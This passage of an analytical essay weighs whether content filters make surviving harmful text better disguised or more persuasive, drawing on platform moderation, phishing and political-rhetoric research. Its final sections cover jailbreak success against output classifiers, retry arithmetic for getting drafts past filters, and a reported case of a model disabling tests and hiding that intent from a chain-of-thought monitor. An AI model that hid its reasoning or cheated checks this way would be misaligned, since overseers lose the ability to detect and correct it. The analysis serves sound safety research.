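Unlike an output filter, the campaign also removed whole pages and groups. By February 2022, 37 of the 114 anti-vaccine pages and 28 of the 92 anti-vaccine groups were gone. Removing a page deletes all its posts, harmful or not, and cuts its administrators off from their followers. Some, perhaps most, of the fall in posts came from these closures rather than from judgements about individual texts. A filter that blocked single posts and left the pages open might have produced less displacement, or more rewriting.

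### Where the audience went

This study found clearer evidence of displacement than of disguise. Links to BitChute, Rumble and Gab, social platforms with looser rules, became about three times as common on anti-vaccine pages and in groups. In the groups, these posts' share of all engagement also grew to about seven times its earlier level. Facebook's campaign can't be the only cause, because YouTube and Twitter started removing COVID-19 misinformation in the same period, and people who wanted to share a video that YouTube had taken down had to link to it somewhere else.

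Other movement stayed within Facebook. Five anti-vaccine groups changed their settings from public to private, so the researchers could no longer observe them. Some pages and groups had been posting the same links within seconds of each other so that a copy would survive if Facebook removed one. This coordination fell to 41% of the expected level, but new groups formed and reconnected some of the clusters Facebook had broken up.

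Even readers may have adapted to how Facebook ranked posts. In September 2020, Facebook stopped counting angry reactions in its ranking. On anti-vaccine pages, the odds of an angry reaction then fell to about half the expected level, while other reactions became more common. Broniatowski and colleagues think users were choosing reactions that would promote the posts. Stories of injury and death may also have made readers sad where earlier posts had made them angry.

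Displacement can count for or against the harm claim. People who follow a link to Gab may find worse material there than Facebook would have allowed. But people who don't follow it see less of the banned speech than they otherwise would have, and any study that looks only at those who moved leaves them out. The link counts show that the groups promoted a way to move, but not how many people left.

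### What deletion does to the person who posted

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues provide better evidence on filters that judge one text at a time. They compared comments that scored just above and just below Facebook's deletion threshold on a classifier for violence and incitement. The study covered public English-language comments by 1.3 million adults in the United States in the summer of 2022.

Facebook deletes some comments below the threshold after users report them and leaves up some above it, so the threshold doesn't perfectly separate deleted comments from the rest. The researchers correct for this by dividing the jump in later behaviour at the threshold by the jump in the chance of deletion. For example, if crossing the threshold made deletion 50 percentage points more likely and reduced later violations by 0.06 per person, each deletion would have prevented 0.06/0.5 = 0.12 violations.

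In the week after losing a comment, first-time offenders had an estimated 0.12 fewer comments hidden or deleted. They also wrote about 4.6 fewer posts and comments, compared with a typical 13 for people just below the threshold. This drop in activity wore off. After four weeks, the difference in total activity was about 2 and no longer statistically significant, but users who had lost a comment still had 0.19 fewer comments hidden or deleted.

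Deletion therefore didn't work only by driving people away, though the new comments may have been better disguised rather than milder. The effect was similar for repeat offenders, whom Facebook also suspended for a day, with an estimated 0.28 fewer violations over four weeks. If people mainly responded by learning to disguise threats, repeat offenders might have less left to learn, but their sample was much smaller and the estimate is too uncertain to support much of an argument.

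The effect on other people is more informative. In threads with 20 or fewer comments at the time, deleting one comment reduced the number of later comments that Facebook hid or deleted by about 0.95, from an average of 1.5 in threads just below the threshold. When the researchers left out comments by the person whose comment had been deleted, the reduction was still 0.88. Facebook doesn't tell other users about deletions, so they had no particular reason to start disguising what they wrote. Most likely they were calmer because they hadn't read the deleted comment, or because the argument was shorter. The threads also ended up with about 13 fewer comments than the expected 28, which accounts for some of the reduction.

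This is some of the best evidence that filtering can reduce harm beyond the blocked text. But the effect was not significant in longer threads, and the estimates apply only to comments close to the threshold, not to the most violent ones.

Hiding comments had almost no effect on anyone's later behaviour. For first-time offenders, the estimate was an increase of 0.007 in later violations, and the confidence interval excludes a reduction larger than 0.011, about a tenth of the effect of deletion. This part of the study included more than 700,000 users, so the result isn't due to a shortage of data. One likely reason is that Facebook sends a warning when it deletes a comment, while a hidden comment stays in the thread for anyone who chooses to see all comments. An author who doesn't notice that a comment was hidden has no reason to give up or rewrite it. Hiding still reduces how many people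 see the comment, but the study didn't set out to measure that.

Comments just below the deletion threshold were usually hidden, so the study compares deletion with hiding, not with doing nothing. If hiding has any effect near that threshold, the full effect of deletion is larger than the estimates.

### Warnings before posting

Twitter's experiment with prompts gives the most direct count of how people react, because the researchers could compare each draft reply with the version the user sent. Based on the proportions Katsaros and colleagues found, users cancelled or softened about 17 of every 100 prompted replies. In about 4 of every 100, the only change was a masked swear word.

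Users sent another 69 replies unchanged, which a real filter would have prevented. If each of those users had instead disguised the reply, softened it or given up, at least 42 of the 69 would have had to choose disguise for it to be more common overall than softening and giving up combined. That is possible, since people who ignored the prompt were presumably more determined than those who didn't. But they would have had to behave quite differently from the people who changed their replies.

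The experiment also produced a sign of real improvement that doesn't depend on inspecting the edits. Replies to prompted users were about 6% less likely to be offensive. If users had only masked their insults, the people they insulted would probably have answered just as angrily. Gizmodo also reported that 20% fewer users posted five or more offensive tweets during the experiment, so the effect wasn't limited to people who had lost their temper once.

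News sites have had similar experiences. *Posting Content and Comments*, a platform design guide from the Anti-Defamation League, quotes someone involved with a system that lets commenters revise a flagged comment. He acknowledged that some people used the chance to revise to trick the system, though fewer than expected. This is one person's impression, without numbers, but it fits the Twitter figures.

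The effect of a prompt seems to depend on whether it concerns something the user has just written. Celadin and Capraro (2024) showed 4,081 people one of seven general messages, such as appeals to empathy, reputation or social norms, as they entered an imitation social media feed. None of the messages significantly changed how people engaged with harmful content. The setting was artificial, and engaging with other people's posts isn't the same as writing one's own. Still, people can't learn from a general appeal to be civil which of their words might be a problem, so it offers little help to someone who wants to behave better or avoid detection.

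### When platforms relax their rules

If filters push people to disguise what they say, relaxing the filters should bring back open slurs and make coded ones rarer. Researchers could check this after Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) in October 2022 and after Meta decided in January 2025 to allow more speech.

A rise in slurs alone would not show that users had been disguising their language because of filtering. Hostile people may have joined the site because they expected looser rules, or existing hostile users may have posted more overall. Researchers would need to follow the same users and find that their coded language declined as their openly hostile language increased.

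Meta's own prevalence figures barely changed in most areas, but they can't show whether open abuse has replaced coded abuse, even on a large scale. The company measures prevalence against its current rules, so an insult that the new rules permit no longer counts as a violation.

Comparing platforms that have different rules is a weaker test, but it avoids this problem. For example, Stewart and colleagues used a sample from Twitter, which did not restrict the tags, and 85% of the tweets used only the standard ones. Instagram's users would presumably have written in roughly the same way without restrictions.

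*Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (Lerman, Chu and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader comparison across Twitter, TikTok and Reddit. It uses 2.6 million tweets about eating disorders, dieting and body image from October 2022 to March 2023, and nearly 15,000 TikTok videos and about 400,000 Reddit posts and comments from longer periods. TikTok blocked searches for pro-anorexia terms and directed people to sources of help. In 2018, Reddit banned forums that glorified anorexia. Twitter had rules against pro-anorexia content but enforced them loosely.

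Discussions on Twitter were the most toxic of the three platforms, and content that glorified anorexia flourished there in close-knit groups with few outside connections. On the other two platforms, conversations focused more on recovery and were more mixed with ordinary talk about diet and fitness. The harm claim would predict the opposite if stricter moderation simply concentrated the worst material where it was applied.

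Twitter's loose enforcement may not have caused the whole difference. Some people who lost their forums on Reddit may have moved to Twitter, which would partly explain both Reddit's improvement and Twitter's problem. Lerman and colleagues also measured toxicity with a classifier. If people on TikTok and Reddit disguised their language more, a classifier would tend to underestimate how harmful it was, for the same reason a filter would. This objection applies less to the finding about recovery, because the researchers also examined what people discussed and how the groups were connected.

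The study also doesn't show what changed when Musk took over, because its tweets begin in the month of the purchase. Lerman and colleagues cite an earlier finding that posts mentioning self-harm rose by 500% between October 2021 and August 2022, before the purchase.

Coded language might persist for years after a platform relaxes its rules, even if a filter was the original reason for it, which complicates the reverse test. Members of Twitter's pro-anorexia community used a coded name for the community, and in March 2023 anyone could still search for that name and find posts encouraging people to restrict their food. Twitter wasn't blocking the name, but members kept using it, probably because it helped them find each other.

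### Posts near the limit

In 2018, Facebook claimed that engagement rises as posts get closer to the limit of what it allows. If so, posts that barely pass moderation attract the most attention, which seems to support the worry that output filters select for more polished and persuasive harmful content.

Facebook's claim suggests the reverse for sorting, which would lower the average engagement of the posts that remain. If engagement keeps rising with harmfulness past the limit, the posts Facebook removes would have been more engaging than the ones it allows. This is the case where r is positive in the bell-curve model. However, Facebook's claim covered only posts it allowed, so it doesn't establish whether the pattern continues past the limit.

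Someone who wants attention has a reason to write as close as possible to the limit of what a platform allows, and someone whose post has been blocked has a reason to tone it down just enough to get it through. Over time, posts could cluster just within the limit. They would be milder than their first versions, but they could also be more extreme than what a cautious person would have written without knowing where the limit was.

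Platforms can reduce the incentive to post just within the rules by showing borderline posts to fewer people. Facebook does this when it hides comments that score just below the threshold for deletion. Someone who writes such a comment avoids a warning but loses most of the attention that made posting near the limit attractive.

Engagement is also a poor proxy for persuasiveness. Facebook's measure counts angry replies as well as approving ones, and a post can get thousands of comments from people who disagree with it.

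## Is polished or disguised harmful text more persuasive?

Phishing gives a better measure of persuasiveness than likes and comments do, because a reader who clicks the link in a scam email has done the first thing the sender wanted. Many organisations send their staff fake phishing emails as training, so researchers can compare texts without anyone losing money. Most recent trials compare AI-written emails with human-written ones. These trials are informative about polish because language models write fluent, correct prose by default. The best evidence on disguise comes from experiments on racism and rudeness in politics.

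### Does polish draw more clicks?

Czybik and colleagues tested their personalised emails as part of phishing training at TU Braunschweig, a German university. They sent each of 7,741 employees one of four kinds of email.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Share of delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
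| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The paper reports a figure of 10.0% for the AI-personalised emails, but that is a share of emails sent, while its other three rates are shares of emails delivered.

Polish alone had no measurable effect on clicks. Given the number of recipients, the true effect of the AI-written generic email could be anywhere from about 1.6 percentage points fewer clicks to 0.9 points more. It would have been easy to miss a one-fifth increase in the click rate, but not a doubling.

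The two generic emails also differed in more than polish. The human-written one was a password notice much like those in the university's earlier training, and the AI-written one was an invitation to a staff survey. Employees had more reason to recognise the password notice as phishing, which should have given the AI-written email an advantage, but the AI-written email did no better. Among the 19 people who clicked and then filled in a questionnaire, those who had received the AI's generic email tended to find it more plausible. That is too few people to rely on, but a text can seem more convincing without more people acting on it.

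Personal detail clearly increased clicks, but probably by less than the near tripling in the headline result, because the two groups contained different people. The AI could personalise emails only for employees with public information online, while most of the generic emails went to employees without any. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 employees who had public information. They clicked about 6% of the time on average, and between 3.3% and 7.6% depending on the subgroup and the email. Compared with this group, personalisation by AI raised clicks by a factor of about 1.8, which is still too large a difference to be chance.

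The person who personalised emails by hand was a senior researcher with expertise in phishing, using the same kind of public information and spending seven minutes on each email. Only 99 of these emails were delivered, so their true click rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 33%, but even 16% is well above the AI's rate. The AI models were small, ran on the team's own hardware, and were far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. But even small models write grammatical sentences, so the person's advantage probably came from what the emails said.

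Similarly, the AI's emails did worst with the people it had found the most about, who clicked about half as often as the others. When the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased more and kept fewer concrete facts about the recipient. The prose was presumably just as smooth, but it had less to do with the reader. People with a large public profile may also be more careful, but they clicked on generic emails only slightly less often than others.

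### What the university's filter did

The university let all these emails bypass its spam filter so that the trial would measure readers' behaviour. When the researchers ran their emails through the filter, it flagged 1 of 3,949.

This filter performed badly, but that is not evidence that it selects for persuasive text. The filter in the worked example raised the average persuasiveness of what got through because it blocked most of the crude messages. This one let through practically everything, including the dull generic emails, so it left the average almost unchanged.

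Real phishing is easier to catch than these emails were. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports that the security team at a large American university found its filters had detected 18,693 phishing attempts in 60 days and missed 934 that led to incidents. Criminals often reuse text and links that people have already reported, while researchers write new emails for each trial. Much of a filter's success therefore depends on whether a message's text or links have been reported before, which has little to do with how well the message is written.

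### Why other trials favoured AI

Bethany and colleagues also ran the best-controlled comparison of AI and human writing. They gave GPT-4 and a communications professional the same three instructions, then lightly edited the professional's emails so that each pair matched in sender, subject, personal detail and urgency. The university sent the emails to 9,129 employees, again bypassing the filters. The table shows the share of recipients who clicked.

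| Apparent sender and subject | Professional | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient's supervisor, about training | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| The university, about a coming event | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| An unknown colleague, about a job | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| All emails | 10.9% | 12.2% |

GPT-4 did clearly better only with the email about an event. The paper marks the overall difference as statistically significant, but its test statistic of 1.84 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07 on the usual two-sided test, slightly above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Even with more recipients, the difference for the event email could reflect one good draft rather than a general advantage of AI writing, because each author wrote only one email per subject.

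The trial shows that GPT-4 could match a professional, but it doesn't show that polished emails work better than clumsy ones, because the professional's emails were already polished. The apparent sender and subject mattered much more than who wrote the email. Employees were more than four times as likely to click on emails that seemed to come from their supervisor as on the job offers, whether GPT-4 or the professional had written them.

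Employees gave similar reasons. Of the 463 people who went on to enter data, 34 answered a questionnaire. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rating was 4.77 for the statement that the internal address had influenced their trust, and 3.43 for a statement about urgency. Some said they had checked the email for typing errors. Correct spelling may have removed a reason for suspicion, but people mostly gave the address and the subject as their reasons for clicking.

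Two smaller trials reported much higher click rates. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) sent 112 students and others at a university emails about a gift card from the same coffee chain. A real phishing email found online drew clicks from 19–28% of its recipients, and one written by GPT-4 drew clicks from 30–44%. Emails that people wrote using expert rules for phishing drew 69–79%, and combining GPT-4 with the rules drew 43–81%.

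The shared subject makes this the best evidence that AI's polish helps, but it is still weak. Each group had about 28 people, so GPT-4's email got perhaps 8 to 12 clicks and the ordinary phishing email 5 to 8, a difference that could easily be chance. The advantage of the expert rules over GPT-4 is much larger and harder to attribute to chance. Spelling is only one of many points in those rules, and many of the others concern whether the message makes sense to the recipient.

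By the following year, AI-written phishing emails had matched those written by human experts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, divided 101 people into four groups. The click rate was 12% for ordinary spam, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that AI had researched and written alone, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the same experiment and reports the same figures, so it doesn't count as a second confirmation.

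Each group had about 25 people, so 12% is three clicks and the difference between 54% and 56% is negligible. The difference between 12% and 54% is real, but the emails differed in more than polish. The AI's emails referred to each recipient's own work, and the experts' email offered research jobs that suited nearly everyone in the group. About 40% of the people who gave reasons in the two AI groups said that personal detail had increased their trust, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the spam group. Participants rated the presentation of the AI's and the experts' emails as equally trustworthy.

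The people in the two small trials had also signed up for a study and expected to receive marketing emails, while TU Braunschweig had warned its staff a week in advance that fake phishing was coming. These differences, along with the stronger AI model that Heiding and colleagues used in 2024, probably explain much of the gap between 54% and 10%. Click rates can therefore be compared directly only within a trial.

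For the email that 12% of readers clicked on, Heiding and colleagues first tried real spam from their own inboxes, but many email programs blocked it, often because people had reported the same text or links before. The researchers then toned the message down until every program they tested accepted it. Researchers have hardly ever rewritten a message in response to a filter and then counted how many readers clicked. The rewritten email was the least persuasive in the trial. Nobody measured how the original spam would have done, so the rewriting may have made it more or less persuasive, but it did not turn ordinary spam into anything like a skilled attack.

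### The Brigham Young study

In September 2026, several news outlets reported that researchers at Brigham Young University in Utah had found that AI writes better scam text messages than people do. According to KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* (2026), AI messages fooled people 28% of the time and human-written ones 21%, and AI matched or beat people "in 80% of cases". The results match those in *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), and they are much weaker than the news reports suggest.

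The study asked 25 people which messages they would click on, but didn't measure actual clicks. Each person received 12 printed messages, half written by GPT-4 and half by students who had taken classes on deception or cybersecurity. Participants ranked the messages by how likely they would be to click, then marked which ones they would click. They chose 42 of the 150 AI messages and 32 of the 150 human ones. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18), and the average rankings were almost identical.

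Francia and colleagues calculated an 80% probability that AI messages have some advantage, however small, but only a 20% probability that AI raises the odds of a click by more than half. Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) also misreported the 80% probability as a share of cases, saying that AI did as well or better "around 80% of the time". It did mention that the study began about three years earlier and used GPT-4, an old model by then.

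The messages' topic again had a larger effect than who wrote them. Participants said they would click on 38% of the messages related to their jobs, but only 19% of those about hobbies and 17% of those about things they had posted online. Their comments also suggest that polish can make a message less convincing when the style doesn't suit the supposed sender. Some distrusted messages that sounded like advertising, and all six who mentioned emojis said these made a message less credible.

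Together, the trials show that AI can now match skilled human writers and that text persuades people more when it is relevant to them. They provide little evidence that polish alone does much, though they don't rule out a small effect. Bethany and colleagues cite earlier research in which human-written phishing deceived people more often than phishing by GPT-3, which already wrote fluent English.

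A single click is also a narrow test of persuasion. In a romance scam, the victim may exchange messages with a stranger for weeks before hearing about an investment. WIRED's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers from four universities, suggesting that AI can run most of such a scam more effectively than people can. Fluency may matter more in a long conversation than in a hundred-word email. But a filter would let through most messages in the trust-building stage, whether eloquent or clumsy, because they contain nothing harmful until the scammer asks for money.

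### Open and coded racism

Political scientists have been testing one form of disguise, the implicit racial appeal, since long before AI could write. An explicit appeal openly blames or attacks a racial group, while an implicit one makes the same point through pictures or words that never mention race.

Tali Mendelberg argued in *The Race Card* (2001) that implicit racial appeals work better on white Americans than explicit ones. Most of them believe in racial equality, so they reject a message they recognise as racist, but an implicit message can stir up the same resentment without their noticing. Mendelberg's best-known example is the 1988 presidential campaign, in which supporters of George H. W. Bush publicised the crimes of William Horton, a Black prisoner who had escaped while on temporary release. In Mendelberg's account, the story lost much of its power after Jesse Jackson, a civil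 rights leader, publicly called it racist.

If this theory is right, it supports the worry about filters better than any of the phishing trials do. Wording that gets past the classifier would also get past the reader's conscience, so a platform that blocks an author's open racism could lead them to write a more effective message.

Later experiments weakened the theory. In *The "Race Card" Revisited*, Gregory Huber and John Lapinski (2006) ran two experiments with more than 6,300 people. They confirmed that people tend to disapprove of explicit appeals, but found that implicit appeals were no better at making racial resentment influence people's opinions. Education seemed to explain why. Less educated participants were less likely to reject an explicit appeal, so making it implicit had little benefit. Better educated participants did reject explicit appeals, but their political opinions already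 reflected their racial attitudes, so implicit appeals had little further effect.

Nicholas Valentino, Fabian Neuner and Matthew Vandenbroek found in *The Changing Norms of Racial Political Rhetoric and the End of Racial Priming* (2018) that explicit racial appeals had become about as effective as implicit ones. Many people still recognised the hostility in an explicit message but no longer objected to it. Disguise helps only as long as the audience would punish the open version, and audiences seem to have become less willing to do so within about twenty years.

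These experiments measure how strongly people's existing racial attitudes predict their views on a candidate or policy after they see a message, which is narrower than persuasion in the everyday sense. An appeal can succeed on this measure without making anyone more prejudiced. The experiments also provide little evidence about the slurs and threats that platforms block most readily, because even an explicit campaign advertisement is usually milder.

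### Does politeness persuade?

Removing the insults from a post makes it more polished and less likely to trigger a filter. There is reasonably consistent evidence that it also makes the post more persuasive to people who don't already agree with it. In Diana Mutz's *Effects of "In-Your-Face" Television Discourse on Perceptions of a Legitimate Opposition* (2007), viewers watched civil and uncivil versions of televised political arguments. Incivility made them regard the views they opposed as less legitimate.

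*The Montagu Principle* (Frimer and Skitka, 2018) found that rude remarks lowered approval of politicians even among their own base, including supporters of Donald Trump. But the study measured approval of the speaker, and readers may think less of someone and still believe what that person told them.

Insults can also divide readers without changing the average opinion. Ashley Anderson, Dominique Brossard and colleagues (2014), in *The "Nasty Effect"*, showed people the same article about nanotechnology with either civil or uncivil comments beneath it. The uncivil comments widened the gap in perceived risk between readers who already supported the technology and those who didn't, but had no direct effect on perceived risk overall. If a hostile post does harm by dividing people, removing the insults could reduce that harm even though readers would consider the argument more fairly.

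So a filter that blocks insults could make some hostile posts more persuasive to outsiders, but only if the author has an argument and keeps it when removing the insults. Many abusive posts contain little besides the insult, and removing it leaves nothing persuasive.

### Which way the correlation runs

In the bell-curve model, sorting makes surviving text more persuasive only if the correlation r between a text's harm score and its persuasiveness is negative. No study has measured r directly, but the evidence suggests that its sign varies with the type of harm.

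For scams, r is probably negative, because scammers must hide their aim from the reader. Features that trigger a filter often make readers suspicious too. In the Brigham Young study, six of the eight participants who mentioned urgent wording said it made them less likely to click. A scammer who drops such wording to get past a filter may lose nothing, contrary to what the formal models assume. The main exception is the scammer who uses a far-fetched story to avoid wasting time on doubters.

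How negative r is depends on the filter. The university filter at TU Braunschweig passed nearly every email, so its decisions had almost no correlation with anything. Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, to rate how suspicious each of 363 phishing emails was. It detected 97% of them, and in a smaller test it had detected emails that had fooled people. A persuasive scam doesn't necessarily get a low suspicion score from a classifier like that. Claude raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true rate could still be as high as 15%, which would be too high for any mail system.

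For hate, the sign of r depends on the audience. Readers who would reject open racism may accept a hint, so r is negative for them. Readers who share the hatred don't need the disguise, and those who don't know a coded expression miss the message. The newer experiments suggest that the first group has shrunk, at least in the United States, so r across the whole audience is probably close to zero. Sorting would then barely change the average persuasiveness of the hate that gets through.

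Bolder political falsehoods seem to be more persuasive. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, 2024) combined experiments on readers with data on how many people saw each of about 13,000 links. Per view, links that fact-checkers had flagged as false reduced people's intention to get vaccinated more than unflagged links did. Removing the boldest falsehoods should therefore lower the average effect of those that remain. Fact-checkers judge truth rather than wording, so their flags are only a rough substitute for a classifier's score.

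But in the same study, unflagged stories that encouraged doubt about vaccines, such as accurate reports of rare deaths, did an estimated 46 times as much total damage as the flagged falsehoods, because far more people saw them. This doesn't show that moderation had made those stories more persuasive, since they had less effect on each reader and many of their authors were not trying to evade moderation.

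Disguise weakens harassment more than other kinds of harmful text, because the target has to understand an insult to be hurt by it or a threat to be frightened by it. So r is very likely positive for harassment, although no experiment has tested this. Veiled threats are the exception. A stranger's message that mentions the school the target's children attend contains nothing a filter would normally block, and it may be more frightening than a page of abuse.

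## What happens when the filtered writer is an AI model?

Spammers and angry commenters can learn from being blocked, but an AI model learns from a block only if its developer trains it on the filter's decisions. Otherwise the model stays the same and writes its next answer as it would have without a filter. Any selection then comes from the filter blocking some answers and passing others, and from users who ask again.

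### Asking a fixed model again

Suppose a user asks a model for a harmful text, and each draft has a chance q of passing the filter. If the drafts are independent, the filter blocks all n of them with probability (1 - q)ⁿ. The chance that at least one passes is therefore:

1 - (1 - q)ⁿ

| Chance that one draft passes | 10 drafts | 100 drafts | 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
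| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A user who can make 300 attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one draft past a filter that blocks 99 in 100. The draft that passes is a random draw from the drafts the filter would allow, so one that passes on the 200th attempt is, on average, no more persuasive than one that passes on the second.

Retrying can still raise total harm. Suppose a model writes crude and disguised drafts in the same proportions as the worked example, so that 16% of all drafts pass the filter. Without a filter, 1,000 users who each send their first draft sway 12 people. With the filter, if each user tries up to 20 times and sends the first draft that passes, about 970 users get one, and those drafts sway 18 people. The total rises because drafts that pass the filter are more persuasive on average than the first drafts users would otherwise have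 sent.

The filter does not help users who can recognise a good draft. If each user always generates 20 drafts and sends the most persuasive one available, they sway about 28 people without a filter and 25 with it, because the filter removes some of the drafts they would have picked.

Real drafts are not independent, which can help either the user or the developer. If the filter blocks every draft for half of all requests and passes 32% of drafts for the other half, the average is still 16%, but only 50% of users get a draft through in 20 attempts, instead of 97%. But a user who finds a way of asking that works can reuse it. Developers can also count failed attempts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company may restrict or suspend accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help. If it closed an account after five blocked drafts, a user facing a 1% pass rate would have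 a 5% chance of success per account.

When OpenAI tests how well its models resist manipulation, it reports how often a model gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts, which is close to (1 - q)ⁿ. The simulated attackers adjust their approach as they go, which makes the test harder than independent redrawing. But the test covers the model alone, without the output filters that OpenAI uses in its products.

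### Output classifiers in use

The best-documented output classifiers guard against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a system that Anthropic built for this purpose. They wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate examples of both, and trained classifiers on the examples. One classifier checks the user's request. Another updates its score of the answer after each token (a word or part of a word), and the system stops the answer once the score passes a threshold.

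The researchers tested the system on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The model alone refused 14% of them, and the model with classifiers refused over 95%. Adding the classifiers also raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points, an increase Anthropic describes as not statistically significant, and raised computing costs by 23.7%.

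In other words, the jailbreaks' success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. If every attempt had an independent 4.4% chance, 16 attempts would give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. But the 4.4% is an average over many different jailbreaks, some of which would presumably fail every time.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version. A check of the model's internal activity, which takes very little computation, screens every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to a stronger classifier. The researchers ran the system in the background on a month of real traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. Some of those may have been harmful, so the harmless requests it would have blocked make up at most 0.05% of traffic. The new version adds only about 1% to computing costs, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional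 Classifiers*.

Testers made about 198,000 attempts to defeat this system, over more than 1,700 hours, and found one serious weakness. It let them get answers to most of the eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One in 198,000 is not an estimate of q, because it counts methods of attack rather than harmful texts, and a method that works once may work many times.

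OpenAI's filter for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, also works in stages. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns a dangerous subject. If it does, a slower model judges the answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The outside evaluator SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. The previous model refused 66.2% and allowed 99%, so Astra refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. These figures include refusals by the model itself, so they don't show how much the filter contributed. OpenAI acknowledged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

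Other developers use similar technology. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that Google uses in its Gemini models, though these check requests rather than answers. In tests for the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), the best classifiers wrongly flagged only 0.01% to 0.02% of harmless answers. An output filter can evidently be strict about a narrow subject without disturbing many ordinary users, which is much harder to achieve with an email filter.

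All these figures measure how often answers get past a filter or how often it blocks harmless ones, not whether the answers that get through are more persuasive than those it blocks. For weapons, persuasiveness would be the wrong thing to measure anyway.

### Why instructions differ from manipulation

Sharma and colleagues argue that a model gives a non-expert serious help with a weapon only if its answers are accurate, detailed and available for nearly every question. Non-experts usually can't tell when an answer is wrong. If a project depends on 20 answers and each independently has a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all 20 are correct is only about 12%.

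So a filter that forces an answer to become vague achieves much of its purpose even if the answer gets through, because fluent prose can't replace missing details. For similar reasons, OpenAI says it worries less about a single answer getting past one layer of its defences, since it thinks someone planning a biological attack would probably need repeated, specific help over many steps. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that answers obtained past safeguards were generally less useful. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the average loss shrinks as models get stronger, from 33.1% for a weaker model to 7.7% for a stronger one.

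Manipulation can succeed with a single message. It often works just as well without forbidden content, as in the early stages of a romance scam.

This limits what the best filters can show about the persuasion claim. The first stage of OpenAI's system checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A romance scam concerns none of these, so other safeguards must handle it. For a fixed model, filters are therefore strongest against harms where persuasiveness matters least. Most manipulative text would probably reach the user on the first attempt, without any selection.

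### When the filter's verdict trains the model

Developers often improve models with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a task, a program gives each one a reward, and training adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. A developer can lower the reward for any answer that a classifier flags. The classifier is then usually called a monitor, and it often looks for cheating on the task rather than harmful speech.

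An invented example shows how training on a monitor's verdicts differs from only filtering answers. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are honest, 19.9% cheat openly, and 0.1% cheat in a way the monitor misses. If the monitor only filters the answers and blocks 90% of the open cheating, disguised cheating makes up 0.12% of what gets through. Now suppose the developer trains the model on the verdicts, and each round halves the weight of open cheating relative to honest answers and multiplies that of disguised cheating by 1.5, because disguised cheating gets full marks more often than honest work. After 17 rounds, over half of all answers are disguised cheating. Redrawing answers from a fixed model could not cause this, because the model would still produce disguised cheating only 0.1% of the time.

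A monitor used in training can also make honest answers more common and eliminate disguised cheating, if honest answers earn more reward than it does. The monitor's effect therefore depends heavily on the rewards.

The best-known experiment comes from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). Reasoning models write out their thoughts, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI gave such a model programming tasks that required making a set of tests pass, and it sometimes cheated by disabling the tests. It often stated this plan openly in its chain of thought, where a second language model, used as a monitor, could easily detect it. OpenAI then penalised the model during training whenever the monitor found bad intentions in its reasoning.

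The model trained with the penalty solved more tasks honestly and cheated less often than one trained without it. But the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating, because the model no longer revealed its intentions. OpenAI concluded that light pressure can improve a model but strong pressure teaches it to hide its intentions, and that it is hard to tell when the hiding begins. It advised developers not to apply strong pressure to the chain of thought.

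This resembles the worked example, in which a filter cut total harm but the messages that got through became better disguised. The experiment supports the disguise claim and counts against the harm claim, at least if harm means the amount of cheating. But the developer loses a valuable way of finding the remaining cheating, which matters a great deal if later models cheat at something more serious than programming tests.

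OpenAI's setup made hiding unusually easy because the monitor had access only to the model's reasoning, not its actions. The model could avoid the penalty by changing what it wrote about its plans without changing what it did. A spammer can't do this because a spam filter scores the message itself.

### Penalising only the answer

One response to OpenAI's result is to leave the reasoning alone and penalise only bad answers. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026) found in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that this can also make the reasoning less revealing. They give two explanations. The first is that the same network produces both the reasoning and the answers, so a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start writing safe-looking reasoning too. The second is that innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to innocent-looking answers, so training that rewards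 those answers also rewards the reasoning that led to them.

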